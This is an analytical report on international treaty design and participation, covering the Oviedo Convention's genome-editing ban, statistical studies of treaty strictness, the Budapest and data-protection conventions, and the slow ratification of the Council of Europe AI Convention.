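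Countries outside the convention legislated during the same period. Belgium passed a patients' rights law in 2002, the same year as Spain. Poland, Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden followed between 2009 and 2015. *Why eight EU Member States signed, but not yet ratified the Convention* (Goffin, Borry and colleagues, 2008) covers eight countries, of which only Finland, France and Latvia have ratified since the study. Seven of the eight nevertheless had a patients' rights law by 2015. A European trend towards stronger patients' rights explains these laws better than ratification does. The convention may have strengthened that trend by giving legislators everywhere a model text, but comparing parties with non-parties would not show this.

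It is also hard to learn much about hospitals or newer fields of medicine by comparing statutes. Yotova (2023), in *Report on the replies to the questionnaire on patients' rights legislation*, surveyed the Council of Europe's members and received replies from 19 of them and one observer state. Every state that answered the question had some legislation on patients' rights, but 6 of the 20 listed no law on genetics, and only 3 required health professionals to take courses on human rights. The convention has four articles on the genome, so a party without a genetics law would have trouble showing that it had carried them out. Yotova did not identify the countries, and more than half of the members did not reply.

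### Article 13 after the arrival of gene editing

When governments adopted Article 13, no one could reliably edit the genes of a human embryo. That changed after 2012, when scientists showed they could program a molecular tool, CRISPR-Cas9, to cut DNA at a chosen point. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. China is not a party to the convention. Scientists and ethicists around the world condemned the experiment.

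Many countries ban heritable genome editing without being bound by the Oviedo Convention. *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, cites a 2020 survey that found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with edited embryos or reproductive cells, and none explicitly permitted it. The convention had 29 parties at the time, so at least 46 countries had a ban without being bound by the treaty. One of them is Germany, whose Embryo Protection Act dates from 1990, seven years before the convention opened for signature. British law bars clinics from implanting embryos whose nuclear DNA has been altered.

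Parties and comparable non-parties have much the same law on heritable editing. Ratification mainly makes that law harder to change. The British parliament could lift its ban with an ordinary act, whereas France would also have to withdraw from the convention or persuade the other parties to amend it. A government that wants to bind itself would value that obstacle, but no party has yet tried to legalise heritable editing, so nobody knows how effective the obstacle would be.

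The convention is difficult to amend and has never been amended. The expert committee must adopt the new text by two-thirds of the votes cast, and the Committee of Ministers must approve it. All 46 members of the Council of Europe may vote in the expert committee, including those that never joined the convention. If all of them voted, an amendment would need 31 votes, the same as the number of parties. It would take effect after five parties had accepted it, but only for those that had. A revised Article 13 could therefore bind five countries while the other 26 kept the old ban.

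The committee began to re-examine Article 13 in November 2020. In June 2021, as the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* (2021) announced, it decided on clarifications and no revision. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) explain that, in view of the science and the ethical issues, the conditions for changing the article "were not met". The document does not state what those conditions are. The clarifications, which a successor committee agreed in 2022, cover several points that had caused confusion:

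- The article applies to research as well as to treatment.
- Nobody may use edited embryos, eggs, sperm or their precursor cells for procreation.
- Scientists may edit them in the laboratory to learn about disease, with approval from an ethical or regulatory body.
- "Disease" has its accepted international medical meaning, as in the World Health Organization's classification, so improving a healthy person's traits does not qualify.

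Clarifications are far easier to agree on than amendments because they don't need ratification. They can settle what a vague word means, but they cannot permit something the text forbids.

### The arguments over revising the ban

Before the re-examination, Sykora and Caplan (2017) argued in *The Council of Europe should not reaffirm the ban* that the ban would prevent European research into new treatments for inherited disease while other parts of the world moved ahead. The 2022 clarifications partly address this objection, since Article 13 does not prevent laboratory work on embryos that will not be implanted. Article 18 may be the greater obstacle to research, because it prohibits creating embryos for that purpose. Scientists prefer to edit embryos at the one-cell stage, but those left over from fertility treatment are usually several days old. The objection still applies to treatment,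 because even a technique shown to be safe would remain illegal in every state that is a party to the convention.

Schennach defends the ban even if editing becomes safe. Its effects might take generations to appear and could not be reversed, and the people affected cannot consent. Treating disease could also lead to enhancement, which only the rich might be able to afford. The Geneva Statement, published by critics of heritable editing through the Center for Genetics and Society, adds that governments introduced these bans to protect children's wellbeing and to prevent a new eugenics (*Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

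The irreversible risk is a better reason for a ban than the lack of consent, particularly because few people would benefit from editing. Nobody consents to the genes they are born with, and parents already make decisions that affect their descendants, so the lack of consent cannot by itself justify a ban. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have an unaffected child by testing embryos before implantation. Schennach accepts that editing might be the only way for a very small number of couples to have a healthy, genetically related child. But the fewer such couples there are, the less a permissive rule would achieve, and the harder it is to believe that clinics would treat only them. Schennach's warning that the technology could "end up wiping out the human race" goes well beyond the evidence in the report.

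Scientific organisations object to heritable genome editing mostly on grounds that could disappear. The organisers of an international summit on genome editing concluded in March 2023 that nobody had yet shown it to be safe and effective, and said it would also need legal approval and strict oversight. Two European societies, for human genetics and for reproductive medicine, favour regulating it once the safety problems are solved. If they are solved, the convention's ban will lose its main scientific justification, and the parties will have to decide whether the moral reasons are enough to keep it.

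### Mitochondrial disease as a test of the wording

Parties and non-parties might already differ over mitochondrial replacement, which transfers an egg's nucleus into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria to avoid inherited disease. The donor's mitochondria carry a small amount of DNA, which a daughter can pass on to her children. The Dutch health minister thought Article 13 would prohibit the technique.

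The United Kingdom legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 and, as a non-party, did not have to consider whether Article 13 allowed it. Some argue that replacing mitochondria does not edit the genome. In April 2019 a clinic in Athens announced that a woman with fertility problems had given birth after the same kind of procedure. Greece has been a party since 1998 and has no reservation to Article 13. If the Dutch reading is correct, Greece had agreed to prevent what the clinic did, but no international body was responsible for investigating.

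The Council of Europe's political bodies have since avoided the question. Schennach opposes mitochondrial replacement, but the recommendation in the 2023 report asks for a ban only on editing *nuclear* DNA, which is narrower than the wording of Article 13. The Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2024) used the same narrower wording in its September reply, *Heritable genome editing in human beings*. It urged members that had not ratified the convention to do so as soon as possible, but on national bans it only encouraged members to "take due account" of the recommendation. Only Armenia has ratified the convention since then.

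Interest in heritable editing has revived outside Europe. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that an American company called Preventive had raised $30 million to study embryo editing and was considering working in a country that would allow it. Such a company could operate in a country that is not among the convention's 31 parties, a weakness the Dutch Council of State pointed out in 2000.

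The Council of Europe's *Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine and Health (2026-2030)* (2025) sets out plans to re-examine the protocol on biomedical research, because artificial intelligence and large genetic databases have changed how scientists work. It contains no commitment to reopen Article 13. For the convention's thirtieth anniversary in 2027, the committee will also review how many states have ratified the convention and how they have carried it out. That review could test the convention's effect better than earlier studies have if it also examines similar countries that never joined.

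## Whether strict terms reduce participation

Negotiators often assume that a treaty must be weak to attract many states. Political scientists call this the dilemma of depth versus participation. It follows from the cost view, since stricter terms raise the expected cost of joining. But light supervision is not always enough to bring states in. The Oviedo Convention has no inspectors or complaints body, and a third of the Council of Europe's members have still not ratified it. One treaty cannot show how states would have responded to different terms, so researchers have compared hundreds.

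### Two studies of environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every state. They recorded the features of each text and counted its ratifications up to 2006. They then estimated how the number of ratifications varied with each feature, controlling for the other features and for how long the treaty had been open.

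| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations (numerical targets) | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance to all parties | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries only | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Numerical targets reduced participation, as the dilemma between strict terms and broad participation predicts, but monitoring and enforcement did not. States were also less likely to join treaties that created a new secretariat, which surprised the researchers because they had expected small countries to value a secretariat's advice. They suggest that these treaties also tend to be more ambitious. The secretariat effect was no longer significant when they excluded protocols and analyzed only the 143 main treaties.

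In the model, numerical targets multiply the expected number of ratifications by 0.70 and assistance for developing countries multiplies it by 7.48, so a treaty with both should have about five times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither. The Montreal Protocol combines targets, monitoring and enforcement with a fund that helps poorer countries replace ozone-damaging chemicals. It had 164 ratifications by 2006, more than the 145 the model predicted. The whaling convention, which has targets but no assistance, had 32.

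The 648 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of adding a fund to any given treaty. Negotiators tend to offer assistance when a problem needs both rich and poor countries, and such a treaty would probably have attracted many parties anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this and could not correct for it. Still, assistance had a larger effect among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the help itself attracts them.

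The results for monitoring and enforcement also need caution because the researchers recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions. A committee that reads government reports therefore counts the same as a team of inspectors. The researchers could not rule out that most of the provisions were nominal and gave states no reason to fear them. Similarly, the gain from dispute settlement came mainly from clauses that refer disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. Elaborate procedures within the treaty made no significant difference.

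In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) used much of the same data to estimate how likely a country was to ratify a given treaty in a given year. They followed about 160 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. Hard treaties had almost 24 per cent lower odds of ratification.

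A hard treaty lowered a country's chance of ratifying in any one year by about 0.1 percentage points. The change is small because countries ratified a treaty they had not yet joined in fewer than 1 per cent of the yearly observations. Other countries' decisions had a much larger effect, as moving from the lowest to the highest share of ratifications in a country's region raised its yearly chance by about 8 percentage points.

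Countries whose legislature had to approve treaties by a simple majority were no slower to ratify than those whose government could ratify alone, but requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds, cut the odds of ratification by about a third. Spilker and Koubi had data on constitutional rules only for 2007 and applied them to the whole period, but their results were similar when they excluded the countries most likely to have changed their constitutions.

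The two studies disagree on dispute settlement. In the first, treaties with dispute settlement have more ratifications. The second treats dispute settlement as a form of strictness and reports that any one of the three features is enough to deter states. The difference may arise because the second study controls for how many countries have already ratified. When a feature attracts early members and other states follow them, that control removes some of the feature's effect. The first study is the better guide to dispute settlement because it estimates each feature separately.

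Neither study measures depth, meaning how much a treaty requires a state to change. A numerical target may demand very little, as in the first SALT agreement, while a text without numbers may require a state to rewrite its medical law. Spilker and Koubi concede that their measure captures only how precise the rules are. The evidence therefore shows that strict wording keeps some states from joining a treaty, but it is less relevant to the argument of Downs and colleagues, which concerns depth.

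### Joining a treaty and changing conduct

Uptake and effect are separate outcomes, and other researchers have studied the effects.

The largest review of treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), led by Steven Hoffman. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the review took ten years and found 224 studies measuring a treaty's impact among 24,096 records. Only 82 of the studies could be combined statistically, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

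*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect. In those five fields, the only design choice that showed promise was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference.

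Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that researchers have studied many of the treaties too little to show any benefit, which is different from showing there was none. Their most striking example of harm is the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associate with more child labour. Almost every state has ratified that convention, so researchers have hardly any non-parties to compare with its members.

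Enforcement may make treaties work better and does not seem to drive states away, but these two findings concern different kinds of enforcement, so they cannot be combined to show that enforcement has no drawback. Bernauer and colleagues counted the Kyoto Protocol as having enforcement because a body oversees its implementation. Hoffman's team meant sanctions and expulsion, which few environmental treaties contain and which might well deter states. The findings on monitoring are easier to combine. Ordinary monitoring deters few states from joining and improves conduct very little, probably because most of it is weak.

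The review also found that larger negotiating forums tended to produce treaties with smaller effects, though the evidence is only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think governments weaken a text when they need many others to agree. If so, the dilemma may arise mainly during drafting, before there are any ratifications to count. Bernauer and colleagues also consider this possible.

### Why selection hides the cost of strictness

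Negotiators choose a treaty's terms with likely members in mind. Suppose they are drafting treaties on two subjects, with invented numbers of parties.

| Subject | Parties if the text is lenient | Parties if it is strict | Text they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| States mostly agree | 120 | 100 | Strict |
| States are divided | 80 | 20 | Lenient |

A strict treaty might have 100 parties when lenient terms would have drawn 120, while a lenient treaty on another subject has 80 parties when strict terms would have drawn only 20. Comparing the two treaties would suggest that strictness adds 20 parties, although it reduces participation on both subjects. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues say they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too.

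Selection also distorts estimates of how treaties affect conduct, as in von Stein's dispute with Simmons and Hopkins over the IMF data. Negotiators may accept enforcement mainly where governments already intend to comply, as they often do in trade, and compliance that would have happened anyway is then attributed to enforcement. Selection thus tends to hide how much strict terms reduce participation and can exaggerate how much they improve compliance.

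Choosing between a strict and a vague text requires estimating how much each would change states' conduct, as well as how many states would join. If numerical targets reduced the number of parties by 30 per cent, the treaty would still achieve more in total if each remaining party changed its conduct at least 43 per cent more than it would have under a vague text (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). This calculation assumes that the missing states are typical. The strict treaty may achieve much less if they are the main polluters or the only countries with the technology.

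A treaty with modest duties is not necessarily a failure, because broad membership can sometimes be worth more than strict terms. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a model to compare loose climate agreements, which have many members, modest duties and a short duration, with tight ones, which have few members, deep duties and a long duration. In the model, the loose agreements produce more total benefit and leave no country worse off. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions.

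### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, imposes substantial obligations. Its parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations. The convention needed only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it did so in July 2004.

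In June 2026 the convention had 82 parties. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists every member state except Ireland, and 37 other states. Seychelles and Kazakhstan joined in the autumn, bringing the total to at least 84.

The convention grew slowly at first. The dates in the Council of Europe's *Milestones* show 11 parties by the end of 2005, 30 by 2010 and 47 by 2015. Only eight of those 47 were not members of the Council, beginning with the United States in 2006. At least 31 of the 37 or more parties that have joined since are non-members.

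This later growth followed the 2014 opening of an office in Bucharest that helps countries write cybercrime laws and train police and judges. The timing fits the finding that assistance attracts members, but most European states had already joined by then, so new parties had to come from elsewhere. Cybercrime had also become a much bigger problem.

Membership brings practical help from other countries. Each party must keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests from the others. The convention also connects hundreds of investigators and officials who help one another in specific cases, according to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. Many countries have copied the rules without joining, but this does not oblige police in member countries to answer their requests. The Council of Europe's *The global state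 of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) estimates that 85 per cent of the world's states have used the convention as a guideline or source of ideas.

China, India and Russia are not parties, which limits what the convention can do about attacks from their territory. France and Japan can still exchange evidence without Russia, and each new party gives the existing ones another country to ask for help. A rival's absence would matter far more in an arms treaty.

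Even this convention's members have been slow to ratify a stricter addition. A second protocol, opened for signature in May 2022, provides faster ways to obtain electronic evidence, including directly from companies abroad. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) shows that 48 states had signed it by June 2026 without ratifying. Only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified, one short of the five needed for it to take effect. The subject and the members are the same as for the main convention, so neither explains the delay. The protocol's detailed procedures probably require new laws in many countries, and parties already get basic help under the convention.

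A competing treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025. It covers much of the same subject matter and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Azerbaijan ratified it on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

### The modernised data protection convention

Convention 108, a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, protects personal data. According to EPFL's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with Regard to Automatic Processing*, every Council of Europe member has ratified it, as have several non-members, including Argentina, Mexico and Senegal. In October 2018 the Council opened a protocol for signature that would update the whole text. The updated version, known as Convention 108+, is still not in force.

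The protocol updating Convention 108 originally needed ratification by every party to the convention. After five years, the requirement fell to 38 ratifications, enough to bring the protocol into force among the states that have ratified it. It had 12 ratifications in July 2021, when supporters hoped for many more by the end of 2022 (Dissent, 2021, *Italy, a 12th ratification for Convention 108+*). Portugal became the 29th state to ratify in October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ratified Council of Europe Convention No. 108 on Data Protection*.

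Ratifications then slowed sharply. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* shows only five more by June 2026, from Hungary, San Marino, Greece, Monaco and Moldova. These brought the total to 34, four short of the threshold, and the Council of Europe recorded none from September to November.

Convention 108+ has gained ratifications slightly faster than the Budapest Convention did, with 34 in less than eight years compared with 30 in nine. This comparison slightly favours Convention 108+, because all 34 states had already accepted the 1981 convention. Still, it is not in force mainly because its negotiators set a higher ratification threshold. With the Budapest Convention's threshold of five, it would have been in force by the end of 2021.

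Negotiators set a high threshold for the protocol to take effect because it amends an existing treaty. If it took effect with five parties, those five would follow the new text while about fifty others followed the old one. The high threshold avoids this split, but states that want the new rules must wait for those that do not.

The update offers members less immediate help than the Budapest Convention does. Data protection authorities would cooperate more closely, and parties could not normally block transfers of personal data to one another on privacy grounds. But EU states may still apply the EU's own rules to transfers, which reduces the benefit for countries outside the EU, and EU members already exchange data freely with each other. A committee would also evaluate whether each party's laws and practice meet the standard. A government that already has a modern privacy law therefore gains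 little by ratifying quickly.

### The design choices compared

Some of the choices open to negotiators have good evidence behind them, while others rest on a handful of cases.

| Design choice | Evidence on participation | Strength | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Britain supported a cloning ban but could not join it without the whole Oviedo Convention | Weak: a few cases | Gives states fewer reasons to refuse, but covers less and leaves less to bargain with |
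| Precise obligations | Numerical targets go with 30 per cent fewer ratifications | Moderate: two studies, overlapping data | Loses parties, but makes breaches easier to see |
| Low entry-into-force threshold | Five would have brought Convention 108+ into force by 2021 | Strong on timing, weak on willingness to join | Starts early, but may bind the first parties while their rivals stay free |
| Assistance | Goes with more ratifications in both studies | Strong on direction, weak on size | Donors must pay, and some states may join mainly for the help |
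| Monitoring | No detectable loss of parties | Moderate for reports, weak for inspections | Mild monitoring costs little and seems to achieve little |
| Enforcement | No detectable loss of parties, but most provisions may be nominal | Weak | Could improve conduct, but real sanctions may deter states |
| Easy withdrawal | Flexible treaties tend to gain more parties, though neither study tests exit clauses | Weak | Makes joining less risky and the promise less reliable |
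| Later protocols | Stricter protocols gain parties slowly, as with Oviedo and Budapest | Moderate: consistent cases | Keeps the main treaty open to many, but the detailed rules bind few |

A treaty's scope affects participation because a state can refuse the whole treaty over one article. The United Nations failed to agree on a ban on reproductive cloning when some governments insisted on a wider one. A broad scope can also make agreement easier, since negotiators can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. The kind of problem a treaty addresses may matter as much as the number of subjects it covers. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties on internationally shared resources had about 45 per cent fewer ratifications than those on domestic ones. A state benefits from cleaner seas or a stable climate whether or not it joins, so it can leave the work to others.

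Precise terms can reassure states as well as deter them. The environmental studies counted only numerical targets as precise, and by that measure almost all of the Oviedo Convention is imprecise. But the Dutch Council of State worried most about its vague articles, because it could not predict how judges would apply them. Where courts enforce treaties directly, an exact but modest duty may attract more states than a broad principle.

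The number of ratifications a treaty needs before it takes effect should depend on what states fear. A government that gives up a weapon needs to know that its rivals are bound too, so a high threshold, or a list of states that must ratify, can make joining safer. But any state on such a list can stop the treaty from taking effect, as in the nuclear test ban treaty. A country that joins a treaty to protect its own patients or personal data loses little by going first, so a high threshold protects it less and mostly delays the treaty. A low threshold also lets the Council of Europe invite other countries to join its treaties sooner.

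Assistance is most useful when a state agrees with the rules but lacks the staff or money to apply them. For example, it could help a small country set up a cybercrime unit. It would not have resolved the German dispute over research on people who cannot consent, because Germany already had the laws and officials it needed.

Monitoring and enforcement should also fit the problem. Spilker and Koubi point out that a state cannot sensibly punish a polluter by polluting more. They expect their results to apply equally to human rights treaties, which face the same difficulty, and less to trade, where states can retaliate. Neither study covers arms control, where inspections may expose military secrets and so do a state far more harm than an environmental report would.

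Withdrawal is hard to study because it is rare. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies in which treaties with escape clauses and other flexible terms gained more parties. But an escape clause usually lets a party suspend a duty for a time while remaining a member, so these studies are only indirect evidence about the right to leave. On the self-binding view, easy exit should make a treaty less attractive to a government that wants to restrain its successors. States may also leave just when the limit starts to matter, as the departures from the landmine ban show.

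Negotiators can agree on general principles first and leave the disputed details to later protocols, as they did with the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Its parties adopted a protocol against illegal trade in 2012, which did not enter into force until 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The main treaty was already useful in the meantime, and Uruguay relied on it to defend its tobacco controls before an international tribunal. But if the principles are too general to change anything by themselves, postponing the strict rules may mean that most parties never accept those rules.

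## The Council of Europe AI Convention and its wait for ratification

The Council of Europe's AI Convention is not yet binding. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By early December 2026, it had two. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to monthly lists from the Council of Europe, the treaty's depositary.

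The convention is still waiting for ratifications because EU law leaves only 19 of the Council's 46 members free to ratify. Most of them are small, and the larger ones are in no hurry. The wait isn't explained by strict terms or a high threshold, since the convention requires little of a state that already regulates AI and its threshold for entry into force is the same as the Budapest Convention's.

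### What parties must do

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce all 36 articles of the convention. The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Chatbots and programs that score loan applications both fit this definition. Parties have duties from a system's design to its decommissioning, wherever the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

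The duties vary in firmness, and many come with a qualification.

| Subject | What a party must do | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy (Article 5) | Take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including courts | The measures need only "seek to ensure" this |
| Transparency (Article 8) | Have adequate rules, including on identifying AI-generated content | Firm, but adapted to context and risk |
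| Accountability (Article 9) | Ensure responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Firm |
| Equality and privacy (Articles 10 and 11) | Protect both in AI activities | Firm, but mostly tied to existing law |
| Reliability (Article 12) | Promote reliable systems | "As appropriate" |
| Test environments (Article 13) | Allow supervised experiments with new systems | Parties are only "called upon" to do so |
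| Remedies (Article 14) | Provide effective remedies for human rights violations | Only as far as other international obligations require |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks | Firm, but graduated by severity and likelihood |

Suppose a city uses AI to detect benefit fraud and wrongly stops a woman's payments. Under Article 14, her country must make sure that the system is documented, that she can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. If she had been dealing with a chatbot, her country should have tried to make sure she knew it was not a person.

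Article 16 would have applied before the city switched the system on. It requires national rules to provide for monitoring risks and recording them in writing throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, the rules must also provide for testing the system before its first use and for considering the views of people whose rights are at stake.

The convention itself bans nothing, unlike the Oviedo Convention, which contains outright bans. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes this assessment and decides against any ban has complied. Rotenberg (2025) writes in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that the convention recognises the need to prohibit certain AI systems, but this is a generous reading, since parties only have to consider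 whether a ban is needed.

Supervision under the AI Convention is somewhat stronger than under the Oviedo Convention. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, whereas an Oviedo party reports only if the Secretary General asks. Parties to the AI Convention must also each have at least one independent national body with enough powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance. They will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes but cannot give binding rulings or hear complaints from individuals.

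The convention lets a state keep suitable laws it already has, using the phrase "adopt or maintain" fourteen times. A state without such laws can choose among legislation, administrative rules and other means. Judges would struggle to apply most of the convention's general principles directly, so a government worried that its courts will apply a treaty directly has less reason to stay out than the Dutch government had with the Oviedo Convention.

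### What the negotiators conceded

Rotenberg took part in the drafting and runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group. By his account, the Parliamentary Assembly called for a binding treaty in 2019, and the Committee of Ministers then set up an expert group and later a Committee on AI. Eleven states from outside the organisation joined the talks: the United States, Canada, five Latin American countries (Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Campaigners followed the talks closely, and CAIDP collected the successive drafts, including a consolidated one from July 2023, along with proposed amendments.

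The most important concession concerns private companies. A party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define.

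The objection to this choice is that it lets a party be lenient with private companies, which build most of the AI that people use and where the convention could make the most difference. Its defenders can answer that every party still has to do something about companies and publicly announce which course it has taken. A uniform rule might also have kept out governments that were willing to regulate only themselves. A US State Department statement that Rotenberg quotes praised the convention as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments" and did not mention companies in that sentence. If negotiators accepted the choice to keep the United States involved, it has so far signed the convention but not ratified it.

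A party can also change its declaration at any time. A government that first applied the full obligations to companies could later switch to "other appropriate measures" without leaving the treaty or getting anyone's consent. On the self-binding view this is a serious weakness, because a later government could easily loosen the commitment.

Three exclusions narrow the scope further:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. They must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but other treaties already required that.
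- **National defence.** It is entirely outside the convention.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover systems "not yet made available for use", unless tests could themselves interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The exclusion for defence changes little, since the Council of Europe's statute already rules out work on defence. The exclusion for national security is more troubling because the convention does not define the term. Facial recognition cameras at a border could count as ordinary policing or as protection against terrorism, and each government will initially decide which applies. The EU could easily accept this exclusion because its own AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for national security.

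The research exclusion fits the preamble's aim of promoting "responsible innovation". It also means a company could train and study a powerful system for months before most of the duties began. The one partial safeguard is that parties must exchange relevant information about significant effects of AI, including risks that arise in research.

Federal states also received a concession in Article 33, which lets them enter a reservation limiting their obligations to what their division of powers allows, provided that the central government is fully covered. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the central government must inform those states of the rules, recommend the rules to them and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, federal agencies would have to comply, but the federal government would only have to encourage California to regulate an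 AI system that a local police force used.

No other reservation is possible. The Oviedo Convention allowed more, but reservations such as Denmark's responded to precise wording, and the AI Convention contains hardly any rules that precise. Its negotiators put the flexibility into the articles instead, with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". Every party receives that flexibility, including those that would have accepted firmer terms, whereas reservations would have shown which governments wanted to be exempt from which rules.

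### The declarations of Norway, Ukraine and the European Union

By late October 2026, only three signatories had declared how they would treat private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The others can wait until they ratify to make this declaration. Bosnia and Herzegovina had not made one when it signed, so it had to make one when it ratified.

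Norway chose the stronger option on the day it signed. Its declaration applies the convention's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private actors without further conditions.

Ukraine chose the weaker option in May 2025. It promised "other appropriate measures with respect to the activities of private entities" but did not describe any. It also declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains full control of its borders.

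The European Union took the stronger option. Through the AI Act, it will apply the same chapters to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The EU adopted the act, its main law on AI, in June 2024, less than three months before it signed the convention. The declaration's wording is narrower than Norway's because it leaves out development. A company that built a system in Europe and supplied it only abroad might fall outside the declaration, although the general duty to address risks from companies would still apply.

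The declaration adds little to what European companies must already do. The Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from EU governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, approved ratification in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The decision states that the convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent" and that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the Act and other existing EU law. The EU plans no new legislation, which makes its approval a clear example of the cost view.

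Ratification does add some duties that the EU owes to the other parties. Once the convention is in force, the EU will have to report to them. If it repealed the AI Act, it would also have to show that its remaining laws still gave effect to the convention, or withdraw on three months' notice. But the convention's principles are so general that the EU could weaken many details of the Act and still comply.

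The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act since it signed the convention. The convention has no separate schedule for companies, so its duties will apply to the EU from the day it enters into force. If parts of the Act do not yet apply by then, the EU will have to rely on other laws. The Council's decision lists several, including those on data protection, discrimination, online services and defective products. These laws would probably satisfy the convention because its wording is so general, but they lack the Act's specific requirements for AI systems. The delay therefore affects European companies and citizens much more than it affects the EU's compliance with the convention.

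### Who has signed

Ten signatories came forward on the first day, and eleven more had followed by June 2026.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| February to May 2025 | Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan |
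| September to December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Uruguay |
| January to June 2026 | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | |

Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe recorded nothing further on the convention in November.

Published totals can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Rotenberg counted 37 signatories in January 2025 because he treated the EU's signature as covering its 27 member states. The same method now gives 47. Counts of ratifications can also lag. According to the log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, the EU's ratification was entered almost three weeks after it happened. Shortly before Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified, the database still listed only the EU's ratification.

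### Why EU members cannot fill the gap

The obstacle to France or Germany ratifying the convention is EU law. Where the EU has exclusive competence, its member states may enter into binding commitments only if the EU empowers them. The convention itself allows both countries to ratify. Article 30 opens it to every Council of Europe member, and Article 27 sets out how parties that belong to the EU should apply EU rules among themselves.

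The Council of the European Union reasons that the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that joining it may affect common EU rules. It concludes that the EU therefore has exclusive competence and that "only the Union should become a party". Its July 2025 draft, *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), already contained this reasoning. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EU ministers adopted the decision on 21 April.

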